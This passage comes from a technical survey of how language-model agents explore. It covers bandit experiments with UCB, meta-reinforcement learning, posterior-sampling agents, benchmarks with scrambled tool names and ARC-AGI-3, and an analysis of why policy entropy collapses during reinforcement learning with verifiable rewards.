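Harris and Slivkins go further in separating the two jobs. They ask a model once for a short list of options and let UCB choose among them for 1,000 rounds. In one test, the full set of options was 1,682 films, and the rewards depended on a particular user's ratings. With ten films proposed by Mistral-7B, UCB earned an average total of 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 proposed films it earned 675, compared with 617 for one random film from each of 19 genres.

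In another test, GPT-4o read the summary of a scientific paper and proposed titles. The reward was the similarity between the proposed title and the real one. Five proposals earned 0.68 to 0.83 in six areas of physics, while a method that picked existing titles on related subjects earned 0.39 to 0.52.

A single proposal earned between 0.63 and 0.81, though, so most of the benefit came from a good first guess, and testing alternatives added little. The tasks also suit a pretrained prior, because sensible-sounding titles tend to earn high rewards. UCB cannot find the best option if the prior leaves it off the list.

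The models were weaker at using results to choose an action. Linear regression outperformed them on the room task, even though the rewards in that task were not linear. In these experiments, the models were more useful for narrowing a large space of actions than for choosing among the remaining ones.

### Better exploration or better greedy play?

Lower regret after training does not prove that a model has learned to explore. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways on 50-round games with five arms and tested it on 64 games of 300 rounds.

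| Player | Rounds on the best arm | Rounds on the arm with the highest average so far | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB's calculations | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choice | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

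Every kind of training made the model choose the best arm more often but also introduced suffix failures. The untrained model kept trying poor arms, which is the opposite of Gemma 2's problem. The model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for matching UCB had six suffix failures in 64 games, while the untrained model had none. If the trained model were no more prone to failure than the untrained one, all six failures would occur in the trained model's games only about 1% of the time. UCB had three failures, so there is only weak evidence that the trained model fails more often than UCB.

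The reasoning of this model helps to explain the failures. In 98% of cases it used the formula

average reward of a + C · √(ln(n(a) + 1) / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times it has picked arm a and C is a constant. In real UCB, the logarithm contains the total number of rounds, so the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing. In the model's version, that bonus never changes.

Suppose C is 0.5 and an arm has been drawn only once, leaving its average 1.0 below the leading arm's. Its UCB bonus grows from 0.76 in round 10 to 1.12 in round 150, by which time UCB has tried the arm again. In the model's version the bonus stays at 0.42, so the model never tries the arm again unless the leader's average falls far enough.

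Early in training, the model had written the correct formula but made arithmetic errors. Chen and colleagues think the reward favoured the change. UCB chooses the arm with the highest average in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a student can match most of its choices without learning when to explore. The few exploratory choices have little influence on the total reward.

These results are compatible with Schmied and colleagues' finding that training made Gemma 2 try more arms, because a model can try every arm once and still abandon the best one after an unlucky result. A test of exploration therefore needs to measure both the share of arms tried and suffix failures, which show whether the model abandoned the best arm.

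The trained models transferred to games six times as long and to other kinds of reward. The model fine-tuned on UCB's calculations was the most fragile. After training only on rewards of 0 and 1, it made errors with negative numbers and often did not use its own results. The model rewarded for matching UCB transferred more reliably.

### Training across many tasks

Most tasks have no algorithm like UCB for a model to imitate. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead had a model learn from its own best attempts at ten kinds of task, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. The model made many varied attempts at each task, and training then raised the probability of the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns relative to that of a randomly chosen worse one.

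Training on some kinds of task improved performance on others the model had not seen, which suggests that it learned, in part, a general way of gathering information. However, the tasks mostly reward finding the answer quickly. In the bandit version, the model only has to name the best arm at the end, so it never has to balance gathering information against collecting reward.

The method also uses UCB to choose which kind of task the model practises next, so here it explores training tasks rather than single actions. It favours tasks on which the model's scores vary most relative to their average, because training needs both good and bad attempts.

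Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed what earns credit. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task and asks it to write a reflection after each failure. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, the first attempt receives credit for

g₁ + 0.6 · g₂ + 0.36 · g₃.

A failed first attempt that leads to success on the second therefore receives a reward of 0.6, whereas ordinary training would give it nothing. Success on the first attempt still receives the highest reward.

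Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way and compared it with the strongest ordinary method, using the same number of attempts per update:

| Task | Ordinary training: solved at first attempt → within three | LaMer: solved at first attempt → within three |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% → 44.1% | 42.4% → 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% → 55.1% | 44.1% → 74.4% |
| Webshop (finding a product) | 73.4% → 75.2% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

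On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better within three, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some early reward to learn. In Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, so the gain there must come from correcting mistakes rather than uncovering hidden information. Without the reflections, LaMer solved only 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. The method is a poor choice when an agent has only one try, and training took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another.

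LaMer also transferred better to new tasks than ordinary training did. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of household chore in a text simulator and tested them on two others. On tasks that involved cooling an object, models succeeded 81.0% of the time with LaMer and 58.1% with ordinary training. On tasks that involved moving two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. The new chores took place in the same simulated household and shared many steps with the old ones, so this is evidence of transfer between related tasks, not to wholly unfamiliar environments.

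## Does prior knowledge replace exploration in tasks with many steps?

In a task with many steps, an agent may have to find out what its actions do, where the reward is and what counts as success. Pretraining often supplies some of this knowledge. For example, a model hardly needs to test a tool called "read_file" to learn what it does. Researchers can remove this advantage by hiding the reward, scrambling the names of tools or leaving out the instructions, and then measure how well the model explores.

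### Testing one hypothesis per episode

Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling from bandits to tasks with many steps. The agent draws one plausible description of the environment from its beliefs, acts as if it were true for a whole episode, and then updates its beliefs. Keeping the same description throughout lets the agent follow a long plan to the end.

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) split this loop among three calls to a language model. The agent's beliefs are a written summary of what it knows and how uncertain it is. One call turns the summary into a specific hypothesis, another chooses the best actions for that hypothesis, and a third rewrites the summary after the episode.

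One of their tests is a lock with a code of three different digits. Unlike in the 20-step lock, the agent learns after each digit whether it is in the right place, belongs in another place or is not in the code. The agent has eight attempts to find the code among 720 possibilities. Suppose it samples 4-7-1 and learns that the 4 belongs in another place, the 7 is not in the code and the 1 is in the right place. The code must then end in 4-1, which leaves seven candidates for the first digit.

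With GPT-4o making all three calls, posterior sampling had lower regret on this lock than earlier designs for language-model agents. It also did better on Wordle, where the agent had six attempts to find a five-letter word. Reflexion, one of the earlier designs, has the model write advice for its next attempt. Early on, this advice was mostly to try untested digits or letters, with no plan for doing so. Every design did better on Wordle with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but the best earlier design with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

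Posterior sampling can still waste attempts. In the example, it enters only codes that could be right, so each further attempt tests one new digit. Entering 0-2-3 could not open the lock, but it would test three digits at once. Arumugam and Griffiths also built a variant that weighs an action's expected loss against the information it would provide, and this variant had lower regret on the lock.

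The method failed on RiverSwim, a task in which the agent can swim upstream or downstream along a short chain of states. Each attempt to move upstream against the current succeeds 35% of the time, and the upstream end offers a reward of 1. Swimming downstream at the start earns 0.005 per step, or at most 0.03 over a six-step episode.

With three states, the GPT-4o agent's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes. Switching to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, reduced regret to about the level of the classical algorithm. With four states, regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes even with o1-mini.

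GPT-4o sometimes misread the probabilities in a hypothesis or dropped a possible move from the summary. On the longer river, the o1-mini agent kept giving some probability to moves that did not exist. It also often chose the small reward when its hypothesis was close to the truth. These failures of record-keeping and planning stopped a sound exploration method from working.

A wrong prior causes a different problem. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o first listed possible causes of a complaint and their probabilities. The list sometimes left out the true cause, and posterior sampling cannot recover from that. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the true cause was listed, the posterior-sampling agent did far better than the other designs. Only that agent received this help, so the comparison is not fair, but the improvement shows how much the omission had hurt its performance.

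### Knowing the goal but not reaching it

*Exploration with Foundation Models* separates finding a reward from moving to a known one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Gemini models moved around a grid of 25 squares. When the prompt gave the reward's position, they reached it in 95–100% of episodes. When the position was random and hidden, they reached it in 27–86% of episodes, depending on the model and prompt.

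The models often returned to squares they had already searched, although the prompt listed their earlier moves. A path that snakes through the grid from a corner covers every square in 24 moves. Asking for a plan before each move raised GPT-4's success rate from 70% to 84% but lowered Gemini 1.0's from 68% to 27%.

GPT-4o then played seven Atari games with rare rewards. It received four recent frames and a list of actions, but no rules. The table compares its scores with those of people and Rainbow, a conventional reinforcement learner.

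| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |

In Freeway, GPT-4o recognised that it had to cross a road by moving up, which Rainbow needed many steps to learn. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly named a key as its goal but could not time the movements needed to reach it. This control problem differs from Gemma 2's failure to act on what it knew in bandits, which came from choosing greedily. In Venture, GPT-4o did not even recognise its own character on the screen.

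A language model that knows the goal but plays badly can still help a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO. In one experiment on the game Freeway, the model took over from PPO for short periods at random times. Over 100,000 steps, PPO learned faster with this guidance than alone or with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The researchers chose Freeway because the model's strategy was right and the controls were simple, so they treat the gain as an upper bound. The guidance also increased the computation needed for each step.

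### Finding a hidden rule

An agent searching a grid must move as well as choose what to test. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) isolated that choice in a text game called Feature World, where the agent tests objects of different colours and shapes to find out which feature earns a reward. The agent gets only as many tests as the best strategy would need in the worst case.

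When one feature determined the reward, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the best strategy. Most models did much worse when the reward required a particular colour and shape together, especially with many colours. GPT-4o did no better than random choice when there were more than seven colours, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the best strategy.

In Alchemy, a harder game, the agent uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. The rules are hidden and stay the same for ten trials, so the agent can apply what it learns early to later trials. Without extra help, none of the four models tested improved significantly over the ten trials, partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro already did well in the first.

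Three of the four models improved when the prompt asked for a written summary after each trial. The history already contained all the evidence, so the summaries must have helped the models use what they had found. Telling the models the game's general principles in advance raised average scores even more, since the models no longer had to discover those principles.

Sawyer and colleagues also changed the rules halfway through without telling the models. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered when they had summaries and some background information, but their performance collapsed when they had neither. Each condition had only ten episodes, so small differences between models mean little.

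### Intending to explore

Scientific experiments combine rich prior knowledge with noisy results. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets. For each dataset, each model chose ten batches of experiments to find the best combination of components, such as the ingredients of a chemical reaction.

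The experiment used three versions of the prompt to measure the value of prior knowledge. The first gave real chemical names and properties. The second mostly replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the properties. The third disguised the task completely, with options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

The full prompt saved about one batch of experiments on average compared with the disguised one, but the 95% interval was −0.21 to 2.58 batches. The full prompt often did no better than the version with generic labels, so the properties seem to have mattered more than the names. Some prior knowledge was misleading. For example, the protein name "TrpB" led GPT-5.4 to choose too many amino acids of one type, although that type was worse on average.

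Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. Akke and colleagues used another language model to score how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore, then compared the scores with the experiments the models chose. The scores did not correlate with how rare the choices were or how much they differed from earlier ones, and correlated only weakly with how much the batch of experiments widened the range of options tried.

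The models mostly chose experiments similar to those already listed in the prompt. Akke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of skill at finding informative experiments, not a lack of intention. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the study's measures of exploration. Giving them a tool that supplied predictions and uncertainty estimates made all three correlations positive, although the models still explored less than the tool's own uncertainty-based strategies.

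Exploration increased again when Akke and colleagues removed past results from the prompt, so that the model could learn from them only through the tool. This supports their view that models stay too close to examples they can see. However, the model also relied more on the tool's recommendations, which could explain part of the increase. The study found no clear effect on performance, and more exploration is not always better when good options are close together.

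### New names for familiar tools

Computer tools are a good test of how much names matter, because researchers can rename them without changing what they do. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and testing network connections. They then replaced each tool's name with a random code and disguised its inputs and outputs. To complete an episode, a model had to solve five tasks in a row.

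| Model | Episodes completed, real names | Episodes completed, scrambled names | Average actions in completed episodes, real → scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 25.6 → 115.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 25.1 → 80.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 25.2 → 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 27.6 → 106.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 25.0 → 86.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 25.0 → – |
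| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | – |

Without familiar names, the three best models could still discover what the tools did, but they needed three to five times as many actions. For these models, familiar names replaced exploration they were able to do. Most of the other models needed the names to succeed. Some of their failures reflect a lack of persistence, since GPT-5.4 ended every failed episode itself before its budget ran out.

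Toh and colleagues then reassigned seven of the tool names in a cycle between tasks. An agent with a complete list of the old names can find a moved tool by following the cycle. If the old name for reading files now lists folders, the agent should next try the old name for listing folders, and so on. This takes at most six extra calls, compared with about 14 for a random search. Even Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally did not use this method, and their average number of actions rose to 194 and 152, respectively.

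Part of the problem was that the models had tried only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools before the first change. Trying all of them takes 47 calls, and the first task needs only four tools, so skipping some was reasonable for an agent that did not expect the tool names to change.

Names matter much less when the rules are in the prompt. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the terms in the written rules of 35 games and asked models to work out the results of several moves. Performance fell only slightly. The contrast suggests that scrambled tools are hard to use mainly because models must discover what the tools do, not because strange names are hard to reason about.

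Making names less informative can also remove a misleading clue. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested two methods in which a language model helps build a model of an environment. Less informative names for the environment and its objects lowered one method's reward across environments. The other method's reward fell less and sometimes rose, although with only ten runs this could be chance.

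A model has to decide whether something is worth trying even when the names involved are unfamiliar. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents a game in which an agent can collect keys by repeatedly examining doors or combine two objects to build a machine that produces keys. Single letters replace the objects' names, so nothing hints at the machine.

Larger models generally collected the necessary parts more often but were less likely to combine them. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models still tended to win more games, and in some versions examining doors was the better strategy, so failing to build the machine was not always a mistake.

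### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 puzzle games, removes the instructions and the stated goal as well as familiar names. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers excluded words and cultural symbols and tried to avoid similarities to existing games. They also checked that a million random actions would not complete any level after the introductory one. As in the combination lock, an agent therefore cannot rely on random exploration.

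The score compares the agent's number of actions on each level with that of people playing for the first time, and later levels count for more. *Schema* (2026) describes a quadratic penalty for using more actions than the human baseline, so an agent that needs twice as many earns a quarter of the credit for that level. A low score can therefore result from slow exploration as well as from failure.

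All the leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Prior knowledge often misdirected their exploration, because both models mistook the new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and then wasted actions testing the wrong rules.

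Success could also mislead the agents. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what a click did. It kept that theory on the next level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

Some of the low scores came from how the test handled memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level in the standard test.

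By September, GPT-6 Astra had almost solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9% on games withheld from the public. With reasoning effort held constant, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 98.6% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. Memory therefore made a large difference even for a model that could explore well.

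Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. R&D World reports that it needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Blind trial and error can't explain this efficiency. ARC Prize found that Astra turned its observations into short logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves.

These results are strong evidence that a current model can discover unfamiliar rules efficiently, but the score also depends on how well the agent reads the grid and plans its moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception is the main difficulty. Training on similar puzzles could also raise the score. The designers suspect that this happened with earlier ARC benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' colour code even though the prompt had not mentioned it. If Astra had no such training, pretraining must have given it general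 ways to form and test rules, since it could not have known the rules of these games in advance.

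## Why does entropy collapse during reinforcement learning?

In ordinary RLVR, policy entropy falls fast. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the fall in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. They trained the models on mathematics and code, with eight responses per problem, no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the base model.

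On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, those shares had risen to about 94% and 93%.

### A law linking entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues found that one simple curve described the relation between the two quantities in all their experiments:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. One can read exp(H) as the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between, which is 2 when entropy is 0.69 nats. Under the law, accuracy rises linearly as this number falls, and reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero and exp(H) is 1.

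Suppose a is 20 percentage points and b is 70. At an entropy of 0.69, the model scores 30%. At 0.2, it scores 45.6%, and reducing entropy to zero would add only 4.4 points.

The constants hardly changed when Cui and colleagues switched between three training algorithms, and they varied smoothly with model size within the Qwen2.5 family. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code, and it predicted the final score with errors of 0.5 and 1.9 points. The early data alone are enough to predict the ceiling on the score, but predicting the score at a particular later step also requires the entropy at that step, because the formula takes entropy as its input.

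The law describes runs in which nothing keeps entropy from falling, and Cui and colleagues do not present it as universal. They note that researchers who used other starting models, or responses from a different model, saw other patterns. They also argue that the ceiling comes from the loss of entropy rather than from a built-in limit of reinforcement learning.

A good fit does not show that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often lie on a smooth curve when plotted against each other, regardless of how they are related. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a law of the same form, but only for a particular learning-rate schedule and a final policy that always earns the full reward.

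Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had an entropy of 0.37 nats before training, and in one run added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that value. This run ended at 0.31 nats and averaged 45.4% accuracy on five mathematics tests, while plain GRPO ended at 0.018 nats and averaged 45.0%. The model improved just as much with the bonus while keeping most of its entropy, so the loss that the law describes happens without intervention but is not inevitable.

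### How one update changes entropy

The softmax function, which is the sampling formula given earlier with the temperature set to 1, turns a model's raw scores, or logits, z(v) into token probabilities p(v). An update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(v). What matters is how this change compares with the average change across all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. For small changes,

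Δp(v) ≈ p(v) · (Δz(v) − average Δz).

The change in H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) has two parts, −Σ Δp(v) · ln p(v) and −Σ Δp(v). The latter is zero, because probabilities always sum to one and any gain for one token is a loss for others. Putting the expression for Δp(v) into the remaining part gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(v) · (Δz(v) − average Δz) · ln p(v) = −Cov(ln p, Δz).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. So entropy falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already probable, and rises when it mostly raises the logits of improbable tokens.

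To complete the argument, one needs to know how training changes the logits. The simplest case is a natural-gradient step, a form of policy gradient in which each logit changes by the step size η times the token's advantage A(v). Then

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p, A).

A distribution over three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.802 nats. If the most likely token leads to a reward of 1 and the other two lead to 0, the average reward is 0.7, so the most likely token has an advantage of +0.3 and the others have −0.7 each.

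| Token that earns the reward | Advantages of the three tokens | Covariance | Entropy after a step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.7 | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | +0.31 | 0.770 |
| Probability 0.2 | −0.2, +0.8, −0.2 | −0.16 | 0.818 |
| Probability 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | −0.15 | 0.817 |

Rewarding the most common token lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the other two raises it. Natural gradients take a lot of computation, so developers rarely use them on language models. An ordinary policy-gradient step also multiplies each logit change by the token's probability, which shrinks the covariances for the most and least common tokens to +0.10 and −0.03 but doesn't change their signs.

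The dividing line between common and rare depends on the distribution. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that raising a single logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. In the example, exp(−H) is 0.45. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect, so there are four cases, which Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, set out as follows:

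| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response (positive advantage) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Wrong response (negative advantage) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy collapses when the two cases that lower it keep outweighing the two that raise it.

### Why a good prior speeds up the collapse

In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance started large and stayed positive throughout. It was larger on problems the model usually solved than on hard ones. This fits the derivation, because on an easy problem the responses that are most likely under the pretrained prior mostly earn the reward, so training makes them even more likely. If the model's most likely answer is wrong and a rarer one is correct, the same mechanism raises entropy, but only if the sampled group contains that rarer answer.

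A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the 0.02% of tokens with the highest values averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov, a remedy from the same paper, leaves a few of these tokens out of each update. Jin and colleagues compared it with randomly leaving out the same number of positive-advantage tokens. Final entropy was 0.21 nats with Clip-Cov, 0.06 with random selection and 0.018 with neither. High covariance therefore helps identify the tokens that matter, although removing random ones also slowed the collapse.

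### How well the formula describes real training

The derivation treats every logit as if training could adjust it separately. In a real model, all the logits depend on the same weights, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others in many contexts. Tests of the formula have given very different results:

- Cui and colleagues treated each whole response as one action and found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves over training.
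- Hao and colleagues found almost no relation between a covariance estimate for the whole batch and the measured change in entropy, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08. An estimate made separately for each token reached 0.61 to 0.72.
- Jin and colleagues also found weak correlations in five kinds of run. They suspect the optimiser, because AdamW, the standard choice for language models, rescales each weight's update and the theory assumes plain gradient steps.
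- *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared saved copies of models from successive points in training. The covariance formula gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7%.

The last test used the actual changes in the logits, so it checks only the step from logits to entropy, which is close to a mathematical identity and holds up well. The weak results all involve the step from advantages to logits, where shared weights and the optimiser matter. The theory therefore explains what kind of update lowers entropy more reliably than it predicts how far entropy will fall in the next step.

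### The role of positive advantages

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in one run only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and in another only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats in the positive run and 0.88 in the negative run, compared with 0.018 for plain GRPO. Hao and colleagues ran the same comparison and also found that entropy collapsed rapidly with positive samples but was high with negative ones. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy in mathematics was lower in both the positive run (42.3%) and the negative run (42.7%) than with GRPO (45.0%).

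Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model sampling common tokens most often, so that positive advantages mostly strengthen tokens that were already common. This explanation is incomplete, because Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that the updates' effects on entropy would cancel on average if every sampled token had the same advantage and the model learned only from fresh samples. In the three-token example, the model samples the common token 70% of the time, and rewarding it lowers entropy by 0.14 times the step size. The model samples one of the other two tokens 30% of the time, and rewarding that token raises entropy by 0.32 or 0.33 times the step size, so the average change is zero.

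Entropy therefore falls on average only if common tokens tend to have higher advantages, or if some other part of the algorithm makes the decreases outweigh the increases. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same formula and separates it into two factors, the advantage and a tendency that depends only on the token and its context. One can therefore calculate whether rewarding a token would raise or lower entropy before knowing whether the response is correct.

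Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, narrowed the possible causes further. They trained three Qwen3 models and left out tokens in correct responses that the model already predicted with at least 99% probability. Entropy rose over training, whereas it fell when the same models trained on all tokens. Du and colleagues conclude that overtraining on such tokens causes the collapse. But leaving them out removes updates that lower entropy while keeping updates that raise it, which come from correct responses that took a rare alternative at the same positions. The experiment therefore shows that these tokens can control entropy, but not that they cause most of the fall.

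### The two clipping limits

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and clipping limits how far these updates can move a token's probability. With the usual limits of 20%, the algorithm stops raising the probability of a token in a correct response once it has grown by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong response once it has shrunk by 20%.

The upper clipping limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a 20% increase, because that would take its probability to 1.08, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Clipping therefore restricts increases in the probabilities of rare tokens in correct responses, and those increases would have raised entropy. The lower limit also mostly affects rare tokens, because an update changes their probabilities by a larger proportion. It keeps the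 probabilities of rare tokens in wrong responses from falling further, which keeps entropy higher.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* with four copies of one Qwen2.5-3B model. The copies had the same weights, optimiser state and data, and their next update differed only in which limits were active. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper limit lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016 nats. These changes are small, but a training run has hundreds or thousands of updates.

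The direction of both effects depends on pretraining. Park and colleagues' proof assumes that one token has nearly all the probability at each position. In the Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model they trained, the most likely token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. Entropy stayed roughly constant when they instead started from random weights, which give all tokens similar probabilities, and used random rewards.

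Jin and colleagues varied the limits over whole training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch:

| Largest fall allowed | Largest rise allowed | Final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.018 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.539 |
| 28% | 20% | 0.016 |
| 12% | 20% | 0.047 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.067 |

Allowing larger rises had by far the largest effect and left entropy above its starting value of 0.37. Removing both limits had much less effect, as one would expect if the lower limit had been keeping entropy higher.

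Clipping makes the collapse worse, but entropy also falls without it. Entropy dropped to 0.067 nats with no clipping limits, and to 0.118 nats with one update per batch, where clipping never acts because the model has not changed since it sampled the responses. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones, which is another sign that the reward itself contributes. In Jin and colleagues' run with a 28% upper limit, however, entropy rose under real rewards, so the balance between reward and clipping seems to vary with the model and the data.

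### What a fall in entropy can mean

A model that learns to avoid mistakes also becomes more certain. Suppose it has two correct methods for a problem, each with a probability of 25%, and ten wrong answers with 5% each. Training could change it in two ways:

| | Correct method 1 | Correct method 2 | Each of ten wrong answers | Entropy over whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 5% | 2.19 |
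| Outcome A | 45% | 45% | 1% | 1.18 |
| Outcome B | 74% | 0% | 2.6% | 1.17 |

Entropy falls by almost the same amount in outcomes A and B. In outcome A, the model has replaced errors with correct answers and kept both methods. In outcome B, it has lost one method and still makes more errors than in outcome A.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* makes this distinction exact. If p is the chance of a correct response, the entropy over whole responses splits into three parts:

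H = (uncertainty about success) + p · (variety among correct responses) + (1 − p) · (variety among wrong responses).

Uncertainty about success is greatest when the probability of success, p, is 50%, so it shrinks as a model improves beyond that point. Variety among wrong responses also contributes less to entropy as errors become rarer. Only a drop in variety among correct responses means the model has lost something useful, and even that drop can come from fewer wordings of one method as well as from fewer methods.

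The same paper trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR methods on 8,000 problems. The methods' order by total entropy did not match their order by accuracy. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its two models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems. GRPO, which kept more entropy, reached 63.8% and 71.8%. Among the smaller models, the one with the best average accuracy over five tests ended with one of the lowest entropies, while a different method did best among the larger models.

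Each method had only one run per model size, and some of the tests were small, so some of the inconsistency in the rankings may be due to chance. The paper's finding that failed attempts have higher token entropy is better supported. In comparisons of correct and failed responses to the same questions, it held for all 12 trained models and was clear in ten. Some of the entropy that a method preserves may therefore be uncertainty that accompanies failed attempts.

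The researchers also had a language model sort correct solutions by strategy, and checked its groupings against human judgements. Every trained model whose variety they could measure used a smaller effective number of strategies than its base model, but kept between 84% and almost 100% of the original number. GTPO kept 84% and 86% with hardly any token entropy. These high percentages don't necessarily mean that most of the variety survived, because the effective number cannot fall below one. If a base model used 1.2 strategies per problem on average, losing all its variety would still leave 83%.

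### What entropy does measure

Average token entropy is a good measure of variety in wording. In Jin and colleagues' runs, its rank correlation with the share of distinct word sequences in the model's responses averaged 0.88. Entropy's correlation with average accuracy was weak on most mathematics tests but −0.89 on a coding test, where models with lower entropy tended to write better code after training only on mathematics.

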